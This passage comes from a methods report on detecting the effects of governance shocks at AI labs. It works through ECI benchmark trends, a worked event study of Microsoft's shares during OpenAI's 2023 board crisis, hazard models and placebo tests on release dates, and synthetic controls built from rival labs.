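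The running best is the safer choice for studying a governance shock because it uses only what outsiders had seen by each date. But its steps can also mislead, and it can never fall. When the US government withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the lab's running best stayed at 162.5, although the best Anthropic model that customers could still use, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 157.7. A study of that directive would need to track the best model available at each date, which would show a drop of almost five points for 19 days.

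### A model on the wrong side of the crisis

An error in a release date can put a model on the wrong side of a governance shock. Epoch's September 2026 table lists "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" with a release date of 25 January 2024. METR lists the same model, under its technical name gpt-4-1106-preview, with a date of 6 November 2023, eleven days before Altman's dismissal. METR also lists a separate version from 25 January 2024, so Epoch's table has probably attached the later version's date to the earlier model.

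The error barely affects OpenAI's running best on the ECI, because GPT-4 Turbo scores 126.0, which is 0.2 points below the first GPT-4. A small re-estimate could reverse that order, however. The error would clearly distort the record on METR's measure, where GPT-4 Turbo raised OpenAI's best time horizon by 60%, from 5.4 to 8.6 minutes. The gain actually came just before the crisis, and none of the listed OpenAI models improved on it until o1-preview in September 2024. The January date would move the gain to ten weeks after the crisis, making it look as though OpenAI had come out of it stronger.

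Google's record contains a similar problem. Epoch's earlier table has one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 and scored at 132.3. The September 2026 table splits it into a May 2024 version at 127.2 and a September 2024 version at 132.7. The earlier table therefore shows Google clearly ahead of OpenAI six months after the crisis, while the later one shows it still slightly behind GPT-4o at that point. Anyone using such a table should check the dates of the models on either side of the event against the labs' own announcements.

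### The change of pace in 2024

AI progress as a whole sped up within a year of OpenAI's board crisis, for reasons that seem to have little to do with the board. Epoch's April 2026 report tested for this speedup with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight candidate curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data closely, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error over the following six months. Then they added the next model and repeated the process. This procedure, called expanding-window validation, imitates forecasting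 as each new model is released.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across those three. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but there was also only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

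Epoch's September 2026 update puts the rate of progress at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The reasoning line also starts higher, at about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024, which is nearly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

A simple before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the crisis greatly sped up OpenAI's progress, which would be misleading. The company's running best score did not rise in the eight months before the dismissal, then rose by 10.5 points in the twelve months after it. More than 7 of those points came on a single day, 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

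An analyst could also mistake the general change of pace for an effect of the crisis, because the date of that change is uncertain. Epoch's earlier analysis, which covered models up to December 2025, fitted a single bend in the frontier at 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for that date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so a bend in November 2023 would also fit the data. The misdated Gemini model may also have pulled the estimate toward May 2024, where it added a large jump to the frontier.

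Comparing OpenAI with other labs removes part of the problem because those labs also adopted reasoning models. But OpenAI adopted them first, and the scores alone cannot show whether the crisis sped up its development of them, delayed it or made no difference.

### The smallest visible slip

Epoch publishes a trend line with a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, which can help estimate how long a delay would have to be to show up in these scores. Epoch calculated the interval by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the scores and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. Even with no slowdown, about one record-setting model in twenty should fall below the lower bound.

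A delayed frontier has the score it should have reached earlier. Dividing the distance from the trend to the lower bound by the slope therefore gives the shortest delay that would bring a typical model down to the bound:

smallest visible slip = (trend − lower bound) / slope

The slopes here come from Epoch's trend lines before rounding, but the calculation is an illustration and Epoch does not publish it.

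| Date | Trend | Lower bound | Slope, points a year | Smallest visible slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2024 | 129.84 | 124.31 | 6.4 | 10.4 months |
| 1 January 2027 | 169.95 | 166.23 | 14.2 | 3.1 months |

In spring 2024, the whole AI frontier could have been ten months late without its next model's score looking unusual. By the start of 2027, a delay of only about three months could go unnoticed. The scores have become somewhat more precise, but most of the improvement comes from faster progress, because a month's delay now lowers the score by more than twice as many points. At the 2024 rate, five days of lost work would lower it by 0.09 points.

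These figures understate the delay needed for reliable detection, because a delay of exactly ten months would bring the next model below the bound only about half the time. A 95% chance would require a delay as long as the full width of the interval, which is about 21 months in spring 2024 and nearly nine at the start of 2027. Several late models in a row would be stronger evidence than one, but other events could also affect the lab's pace during the longer wait.

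The interval around the trend is wide. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The September trend line was at 168.0 that week, with an upper bound of 174.05, so a model about five months ahead of the trend was still just inside the interval. The comparison is rough because Epoch had changed its method in the meantime.

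All of this concerns the frontier, which is smoother than any single lab's series because when one lab has a poor year, another usually sets the records. A single lab has fewer releases, and its score rises in larger steps. Anthropic's best score did not change between August 2023 and February 2024, and then Claude 3 Opus raised it by 5.4 points, equal to about ten months of frontier progress at the time. The starting point was odd, since the index rates Claude Instant, a small and cheap model, above the larger Claude 2. A slip at one lab would have to last longer than the figures in the table to be detectable.

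OpenAI's case is also harder to measure because only one of the ten models behind Epoch's non-reasoning trend, the first GPT-4, came out before the crisis, and a slope needs at least two points. The trend for early 2024 therefore depends on models released after Altman's dismissal, including three from OpenAI. If the crisis slowed OpenAI, it may also have lowered the trend line an analyst would use to detect the slowdown. Epoch's earlier table lists GPT-3.5, from March 2022, with a score of 118.6. This implies an earlier pace of about 7 points a year for OpenAI, but the interval around that score runs from 104 to 122.

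Sudden speed-ups are also hard to identify reliably. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further investigation.

### Weak points of the scale

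The intervals depend on modelling choices. Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say that this gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A study of one lab needs direct comparisons, because errors that two models share partly cancel out. But the new version is still sensitive to some modelling choices, and within two weeks Tim H (2026) had pointed out one of them in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the logistic formula, a perfect score implies unlimited ability, so the modeller has to replace it with a slightly lower number. Using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied ability by half.

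Scores for old models also change when new results arrive. Between Epoch's two tables, Meta's Llama 3-70B rose from 119.1 to 122.6, which is more than half a year's progress at the rate models were improving when it was released. GPT-5.2 went from two points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro to slightly ahead of it. A study should therefore name the version of the table it uses and repeat its calculation on another version.

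A more basic objection is that labs train their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall ability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a new chief executive moved researchers from coding to images, the lab's ECI score could rise or fall depending on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains, even if the research was just as good.

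The measured acceleration may be partly of this kind. Epoch notes that the three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs can train models against them directly. High scores do not guarantee good work on other tasks. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none of them, including the two ranked highest on the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee.

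Outsiders can score only released models, which may be months behind a lab's internal ones, so looser or tighter release checks can look like a change in the pace of research.

### Measuring from inside a lab

An evaluator with access to a lab's internal results can avoid some of these limits. The most detailed public example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but a study of a governance shock from inside a lab would need much the same evidence.

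Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two or three full-time employees on the work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the benchmark data covered both released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones.

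The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raises a different risk, that Anthropic trains harder for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

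METR estimates that the overall pace is about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR is also confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. An outsider could not have ruled out this explanation, because the labs keep most of their computation figures secret.

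METR's estimate of AI's share rests largely on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the aim was to withhold details that could help other developers. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and describe roughly what they covered.

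The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about twice the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic's risk report and did not see the redacted material. That assessment, the companion paper *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. "Plausible" seems about right, since some of METR's own calculations come out well below a factor of two.

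The assessment also suggests how large an effect an inside study of a governance shock could detect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic while METR's staff were working there. Even if his resignation had slowed the company's research by several per cent, the slowdown would have been too small to detect with an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

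## Event studies of share prices and release dates

A few days of confusion at a lab are too short to show up in benchmark scores, but share prices respond to news within minutes. In an event study, the analyst predicts how a share price would have moved without the event and treats the rest of its movement as the reaction to the event.

MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method back to 1933, when James Dolley examined 95 stock splits and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. The method assumes that investors are rational, so a share price changes as soon as they learn something that affects the company's future profits. Measuring the company's productivity directly might take months or years.

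### The standard method

The analyst first chooses an event window, which is the set of days over which to measure the reaction. It usually includes the day of the announcement and the next trading day, because companies often publish news after the market has closed. Before it comes an estimation window, for example the previous 120 trading days, which shows how the share normally behaves. The analyst uses those days to fit a line called the market model:

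*R*(*t*) = *a* + *b* *R*ₘ(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *R*(*t*) is the share's return on day *t*, *R*ₘ(*t*) is the return on a market index such as the S&P 500, and *e*(*t*) is the difference between the share's actual return and the return the line predicts. If *b* is 1.2, the share tends to rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. The analyst leaves the event days out of the estimation window so that the event doesn't affect the estimate of the share's normal behaviour.

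The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that the line predicts:

*AR*(*t*) = *R*(*t*) − [*a* + *b* *R*ₘ(*t*)]

Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return, or *CAR*. To judge whether it is unusually large, the analyst divides it by the share's ordinary scatter:

*z* = *CAR* / (*σ*√*L*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *e*(*t*) in the estimation window and *L* is the number of days in the event window. If the event had no effect, *z* would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

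Event studies work well when many companies go through the same kind of event. MacKinlay's example uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. On the day of the announcement, the 189 announcements with good news had an average abnormal return of 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104% (*z* of about 9.3). The standard error is small because the random movements of individual shares largely cancel out in the average.

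A study of a single event can't average out unrelated movements in the share price. MacKinlay calculates that if a share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a test on one event will detect a true abnormal return of 2% only 17% of the time. With 20 such events, it will detect the effect 99% of the time. His warning that "tests with one event observation are not likely to be useful" applies to a study of OpenAI's board crisis alone.

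### Microsoft's shares during the crisis

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in November 2023, so the closest substitute is the share price of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to TradingView. There appears to be no published event study of Altman's dismissal. The calculation below shows how one would work.

*How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (Axios, 2023) reports Brockman's account, which puts OpenAI's blog post at around 12.23 p.m. Pacific time on Friday 17 November. That was 3.23 p.m. in New York, 37 minutes before the stock market closed. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) gives its publication time as 3.40 p.m. Friday's return therefore combines nearly six hours of ordinary trading with about half an hour of trading on the news.

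The market then stayed closed while the board negotiated with Altman and appointed Shear. A few hours before trading resumed on Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman (Fortune, 2023). There was therefore no full trading day between Altman's departure from OpenAI and the news that he was expected at Microsoft.

The table uses the simplest form of the method, which sets *a* to 0 and *b* to 1, so the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. MacKinlay recommends this shortcut only when the analyst has no usable estimation window, because the true values of *a* and *b* may differ from these. The index figures are *Reuters* market data from the blog post *Monday, November 20, 2023* (2023). Microsoft's Friday closing price is calculated from Monday's close and the 2.05% rise given in Barkow Consulting's *Is The Altman Premium Worth US$56bn?*, so it may be off by a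 cent or two.

| Date | Microsoft's close | Microsoft's return | S&P 500 return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | $376.17 | | | |
| Friday 17 November | $369.86 | −1.68% | +0.13% | −1.81% |
| Monday 20 November | $377.44 | +2.05% | +0.74% | +1.31% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −0.50%. Microsoft's shares did slightly worse than the market over the two days, even though they ended at a record high. Setting *b* to 1.2 gives −0.67%, and using the Nasdaq Composite instead of the S&P 500 gives −0.84%.

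Subtracting a technology index's return from Microsoft's would remove part of the reaction along with the market's movement, because Microsoft's shares help move the index. The S&P 500 technology index rose 1.5% on Monday, and Carew and Khandekar (2023), in *Nasdaq leads Wall Street gains as Microsoft hits record*, report that Microsoft contributed most to the rise. Using that index would cut Microsoft's abnormal return that day to about 0.55%.

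Testing these figures requires a value for *σ*. The standard deviation of Microsoft's daily returns from 18 to 31 October 2023 was about 2.0%, based on closing prices listed by StatMuse. That is probably too high for normal times, because the shares rose 3.1% on the 25th, after quarterly results, and fell 3.8% the next day. The table therefore also includes a *σ* of 1%.

| Window | *z* if *σ* is 1% | *z* if *σ* is 2% |
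|---|---|---|
| Friday alone | −1.81 | −0.90 |
| Monday alone | +1.31 | +0.66 |
| Both days | −0.35 | −0.18 |

None of these values passes the usual test. Friday's would pass if *σ* were below about 0.92%, so estimating *σ* properly over 120 days could change the result for that day, though not for the two days together. Moves of this size were also fairly common. In the nine trading days from 19 to 31 October, Microsoft's shares rose by more than Monday's 2.05% twice and fell by more than Friday's 1.68% once.

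The estimation window should probably end in October. Quartz reported that Microsoft's shares closed at a record high after OpenAI's developer event on 6 November, though it also credited growth in cloud computing and the purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. If news from OpenAI moved the shares in early November, those days are a poor guide to how the shares behave without such news.

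Counting from Thursday evening, Microsoft had a small loss relative to the market that could easily be chance, whereas headlines at the time credited Nadella with a large gain by counting from Monday morning. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, reported the gain at about midday on Monday, and Barkow Consulting put it at $56 billion by the close. Microsoft would have gained about $20 billion of the $56 billion just by rising with the market. The remaining $36 billion is smaller than Friday's abnormal loss, which was about $50 billion on the same basis.

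Interactive Brokers' *Microsoft Is Trading Near Its Record High. It's Still Undervalued* (2023) gives a share price of $373.07. If that was the close on Tuesday 21 November, the shares fell another 1.2% that day, before adjusting for the market's move. The agreement for Altman's return came late that evening, so 22 November was the first trading day on which investors could react. The agreement needs a separate test because it reversed the earlier news, and the two reactions could cancel out in a shared window.

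A study of the dismissal would be better if it used minute-by-minute prices. The price change between 3.20 p.m. and 4 p.m. on Friday would exclude both the morning's trading and the weekend's news. MacKinlay is unsure how much studies gain from intervals shorter than a day, because such prices introduce complications, but daily prices cannot isolate this event.

### What the share price measures

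Even a large and precise abnormal return would show only how investors had changed their view of Microsoft's future profits, not what happened to OpenAI's research. *Event Studies*, a chapter in an online guide to data analysis, notes more generally that an abnormal return describes how a price moved relative to a benchmark, and that calling it the effect of the event requires further assumptions.

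Damage to OpenAI would hurt Microsoft, which owned a large stake in the company and sold products built on its models. But Microsoft might also gain OpenAI's staff, and Visible Alpha's *OpenAI and Microsoft* treated hiring them as cheaper than buying the company. If OpenAI's collapse cost Microsoft $80 billion and the staff who moved were worth $80 billion to it, Microsoft's share price would not change, even though a leading AI lab had ceased to function.

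Monday's rise fits this account, since it followed the news that Altman would join Microsoft. It also fits the view that investors were simply relieved to know where he would work. Lower government bond yields also supported shares in general that day, according to Carew and Khandekar.

The token of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project Altman co-founded, moved far more in price. Fortune (2023) reported that the token, WLD, fell by almost 10% after his dismissal and then rose by almost 40% as the board considered bringing him back. Worldcoin had no part in building OpenAI's models, but one user of the project's chat server wrote, "I trade WLD just because Sam Altman and OpenAI". The price followed Altman's personal fortunes, so an analyst who used it to measure AI progress would greatly exaggerate the importance of the crisis.

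### Labs without a share price

Only three of the twelve events dated earlier took place at publicly traded companies, two at Google and one at Meta. The other nine took place at OpenAI or Anthropic while both were private. Google and Meta also earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious setback in AI research might move their share prices by less than an ordinary day's trading does.

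Share sales can put a value on a private company. In November 2023, OpenAI insiders were due to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, according to Jones. But these deals happen months apart, and a single price cannot show how a valuation changed over a weekend.

A newer source of prices is cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders buy and sell futures on companies that have not yet listed their shares. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that OpenAI futures fell by 5.0% around the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, while Microsoft's shares fell by 0.5%. The difference suggests that Microsoft's share price only weakly reflects news about OpenAI. However, the paper says that returns on these futures are not directly comparable with returns on ordinary shares, and it does not adjust for the market's movement.

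Investors also need time to understand technical news. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the same paper finds that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had seen how many users it had and read outside analyses. A two-day window starting on the release date would have missed most of the reaction. The reaction to Kimi K3, by contrast, was almost immediate. As with the list of events, the analyst has to fix the window before looking at the results.

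Event studies of bond yields have similar problems. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) tracks yields from 15 days before events involving open and closed AI models. Thirteen days before the events, its estimates for seven-to-ten-year corporate bonds already differ by 6.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) between open-model and closed-model events (*p* = 0.03). Investors may have anticipated the events, but the paper tests five maturity ranges on many days, and some of those tests will look significant by chance.

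### From share prices to release dates

Release dates are available even for labs without publicly traded shares, and they relate directly to the models. An analyst can measure the time between releases that improve on a lab's previous best model, predict how long it would normally be, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted times as the equivalent of an abnormal return.

The disadvantage is that records come at most once every month or two. MacKinlay shows that less frequent observations make effects much harder to detect, even with share prices. With 50 companies and a true abnormal return of 1%, a test detects the effect 94% of the time with daily data, 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data.

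The table lists OpenAI's records, recalculated from Epoch AI's scores of September 2026.

| Release date | Model | ECI score | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.61 | 392 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.80 | 34 |
| 6 August 2024 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.05 | 85 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 37 |
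| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 96 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 120 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 55 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 58 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 61 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 65 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 56 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 49 |

The board crisis falls in the 392-day gap, which is more than three times as long as any other. People could read this table as evidence that the crisis delayed OpenAI's next record, or that it allowed faster releases, since the later gaps are much shorter.

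### Did the crisis delay the next record?

OpenAI had already gone 248 days without a record when the board dismissed Altman. The crisis can't have caused that part of the gap, which is itself twice as long as any later gap in the table. It could have affected only the remaining 144 days before the next record.

The wait was long partly because GPT-4 was unusually good. It scored about 3.2 points above Epoch's trend line for March 2023, and the trend did not reach that score until mid-September. A lab that releases a model six months ahead of the trend will probably take longer to beat it, even if its research continues at the same pace.

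The length of the gap also depends on whether GPT-4 or the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo ranks higher, and the two are nearly tied. If a small revision put GPT-4 Turbo ahead, the gap containing the crisis would shrink from 392 days to 155, or to 317 with the mistaken January date in Epoch's table. An analyst should report all three figures.

Because of the pipeline lag, a delay in releasing the April 2024 model could reflect lost decision time or a change in release checks, but is unlikely to reflect the loss of researchers.

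Even a crisis with no effect at all would tend to fall in a long gap, simply because long gaps cover more days. Statisticians call this length bias. Suppose a lab has one gap of 10 days and another of 90. The average gap is 50 days, but a date picked at random has a 90% chance of landing in the longer one. On average, the gap around a random date lasts

Σ*L*² / Σ*L* = (10² + 90²) / (10 + 90) = 82 days

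where *L* is the length of each gap. For OpenAI's eight gaps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ordinary average is 110 days, but the average around a random date is 221. The 392-day gap covers 45% of the whole period. Finding the crisis inside it is therefore only slightly more surprising than a coin landing heads.

### Did releases speed up afterwards?

A simple count suggests that OpenAI's progress sped up after the crisis. OpenAI set no records in the 248 days between GPT-4 and the crisis, then eight in the 629 days between the crisis and GPT-5. At the later rate of one every 79 days, it would have set about three in the earlier period. If records arrive at random at that steady rate, the chance of seeing none in the earlier period is about 4%, which many researchers would call statistically significant.

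But counting the November version of GPT-4 Turbo as a record raises the chance of so few records to 18%. The calculation also starts the day after a record far above trend, which makes a period without records more likely than the formula implies.

OpenAI also changed what it released. GPT-4 was a rare, large launch, whereas several of the later records are updates or variants of existing models. The August version of GPT-4o beat the May version by 0.25 points, o3-pro beat o3 by 0.45, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29. Counting only releases that raise the score by at least one point leaves gaps of 392, 34, 122, 96, 120 and 113 days up to GPT-5. The last four are about three to four months each, with no sign of further acceleration. Counting only GPT-4 and GPT-5 would leave a single gap of 877 days. The number of gaps therefore depends heavily on how a company divides the same progress into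 products.

Other labs were also beating their own best scores more often. Anthropic, which had no governance shock on the list at that time, went 204 days without beating its best score between August 2023 and February 2024. After February 2025, none of its gaps in Epoch's table lasted longer than 87 days. OpenAI's crisis might have contributed to its faster releases, but Anthropic's shorter gaps suggest that OpenAI's releases would probably have become more frequent anyway.

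### Modelling the chance of a release

A hazard model avoids comparing whole gaps. The hazard is the chance that a lab sets a record in a given month, provided that it has not done so since the last one. A basic version is

ln[*h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*))] = *a*(*k*) + *β* *S*(*t*) + *γ* *X*(*t*)

*h*(*t*) is the hazard in month *t*, and *a*(*k*) lets the hazard depend on the number of months *k* since the last record. *S*(*t*) equals 1 in months after a governance shock and 0 otherwise. *X*(*t*) represents other factors that affect releases, such as the arrival of reasoning models. A negative *β* means records become less likely after a shock.

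The main advantage of a hazard model is that it counts each month only towards the conditions at the time. The gap after GPT-4 includes about eight months before the crisis and about five after it. The model doesn't attribute the first eight to the crisis, which corrects the worst of the length bias. It can also use unfinished gaps. When Epoch took its data on 1 September 2026, OpenAI had gone 131 days without a new record, although GPT-5.6 Sol had come within 0.65 points. The model counts those days as months without a record, whereas an average of completed gaps leaves them out.

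Suppose a lab normally has a 25% chance of setting a record each month, so the average wait is four months. A shock that adds three months to this wait lowers the monthly chance to one in seven, or 14.3%. This halves the odds, from 1:3 to 1:6, so *β* is ln(0.5), or −0.69. The next table shows how likely the lab is to set its next record in various months after the shock.

| Month of next record | No delay | Three-month delay |
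|---|---|---|
| First | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| Fifth | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Tenth | 1.9% | 3.6% |

OpenAI's next record came in the fifth month after the board crisis. If its normal pace was one record every four months, that wait is almost equally likely with or without a three-month delay. Even a ten-month wait would have been only about twice as likely with the delay as without it.

Adding OpenAI's later shocks helps a little. The lab set its next record 144 days after Altman's dismissal, 84 days after Sutskever announced his exit, and 83 days after Murati's resignation. Treating each shock as lasting until the next record gives three records in 311 days, or one every 104 days. In the other 825 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI set ten records, or one every 82.5 days. Waits after shocks were therefore about 1.26 times as long. The approximate 95% interval for that ratio is 0.35 to 4.6, so the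 data are consistent with much shorter or much longer waits after shocks.

This rough calculation ignores changes in OpenAI's pace over time. Two of OpenAI's three shocks came in 2024, while many of the short gaps came later, which would make the shocks look more harmful than they were. Adding *X*(*t*) to the model would make the comparison fairer, but three shocks are too few to estimate the extra terms reliably.

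### Drawing the date again

A placebo test asks how often an innocent date would look as bad as the real one. The analyst chooses a measure, such as the number of days until the next record, and calculates it for the actual shock. The analyst then draws many other dates at random, repeats the calculation for each, and finds

*p* = (1 + number of placebo waits at least as long as the real one) / (1 + number of placebo dates)

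OpenAI's history is short enough to try every possible date. There are 877 dates from GPT-4's release through the day before GPT-5's. On 249 of them, including the day of Altman's dismissal, the next record was at least 144 days away. That is 28% of the dates, far above the usual 5% threshold. Drawing 999 dates at random instead would give a *p*-value close to 0.28.

However, all 249 dates lie in the same gap, the first 249 days after GPT-4's release. The wait from each of them includes the same 144 days that followed the crisis, so the test partly compares the crisis with itself. Leaving out the whole gap creates the opposite problem. None of the remaining 485 dates has a wait longer than 120 days, so the crisis looks extraordinary, but only because the comparison dates come from a period when OpenAI was releasing models more often.

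Neither choice solves the problem that OpenAI had only one long gap. Drawing thousands of dates makes the *p*-value look precise, but it does not add releases. A more convincing version would use dates from several labs and match them on the type of model and the time since the last record. It should also leave out dates close to any known shock, since the lab may have been disrupted then too.

### How many shocks would be enough

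An analyst can estimate in advance how many shocks it would take to detect a three-month delay. Assume that records arrive at random at a steady rate, that every shock adds three months to the average wait for the next one, and that the shocks do not overlap. For an 80% chance of detecting the delay at the usual 5% threshold, the number of shocks needed is about

*n* = 7.85 / [ln(1 + 3/*m*)]²

where *m* is the normal average wait in months. The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% threshold with the 80% chance of detection. The formula treats the normal pace as known exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from an equal number of undisturbed waits, the number of shocks doubles.

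| Normal average wait | Average wait after a shock | Shocks needed if the normal pace is known | Shocks needed if it must be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 9 | 19 |
| 4 months | 7 months | 25 | 50 |
| 8 months | 11 months | 77 | 155 |

A three-month delay is easier to detect at a lab that sets records often, because it is longer relative to the usual wait between records. An analyst might need nine shocks to detect it at OpenAI's pace since April 2024, about one record every two months, but would need dozens at the slower pace that was common around the board crisis.

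Ten of the twelve events dated earlier in this report meet the inclusion rule. They are spread across four labs and almost six years. Ten events would be just enough in the most favourable case in the table, but the labs' normal pace is not known exactly and changed a great deal over those years. The shocks also differ widely in size, so an average could hide a long delay after one of them.

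## Synthetic controls built from rival labs

The tests on release dates compare OpenAI with its own past, which is a poor baseline when the whole field changes speed, as AI did in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models. A synthetic control compares OpenAI with other labs over the same months. It is a weighted average of labs that did not have the event, with weights chosen so that the average tracks OpenAI as closely as possible before the event. After the event, the average is used to estimate what would have happened at OpenAI without it.

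### How the method works

The standard example comes from tobacco policy. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), estimated the effect of Proposition 99, a California law that raised the tax on a pack of cigarettes by 25 cents from January 1989 and funded anti-smoking campaigns. The rest of the country was a bad comparison, because Californians already smoked less and were cutting down faster. The researchers therefore built a "synthetic California" out of other states, excluding those that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own. This left a donor pool of 38 states.

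The best mix was about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut, with nothing from the other 33 states. In 1988, sales were 90.1 packs per person in California and 91.6 in the synthetic version, compared with 114.2 in the donor pool as a whole. Sales in California and the synthetic version had stayed close for 19 years before the law, but then they diverged. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic version.

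In symbols, the estimate of the counterfactual at date *t* is

*Ŷ*⁰(*t*) = Σ *w*ⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*), with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ *w*ⱼ = 1

where *Y*ⱼ(*t*) is the outcome for donor *j* and *w*ⱼ is its weight. In the simplest version, the analyst picks the weights that minimise

Σ [*Y*(*t*) − *Ŷ*⁰(*t*)]²

over the dates before the event. The estimated effect afterwards is the gap, *Y*(*t*) − *Ŷ*⁰(*t*). The California study also matched cigarette prices, incomes, beer consumption and the share of young people, and gave more importance to the characteristics that best helped to reproduce earlier sales.

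Because the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, the synthetic unit always lies between real ones. A regression can give some donors negative weights and so produce a perfect match by extrapolating far beyond the data. Abadie (2021) adds in *Using Synthetic Controls* that the weights depend only on data from before the event, so an analyst can publish them before seeing the results.

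Matching the past is useful only if it helps predict the future. Common forces, such as a fall in the price of chips, can affect every unit to different degrees. A mix of donors that tracks the affected unit through many rises and falls probably responds to those forces in the same way, and should continue to do so. With only a few earlier observations, however, a mix can match them by luck.

To judge whether California's gap was unusual, Abadie and colleagues ran placebo tests on places rather than dates, repeating the whole procedure for each of the 38 donor states as if it had passed the law. For each state, they divided the average squared gap after 1988 by the average squared gap before, so that a state with a poor match from the start would not appear to show an effect. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of any state. If one of the 39 states had been picked at random, the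 chance of picking the one with the highest ratio would have been 1 in 39, or 0.026.

### Why no mix of rivals matches OpenAI

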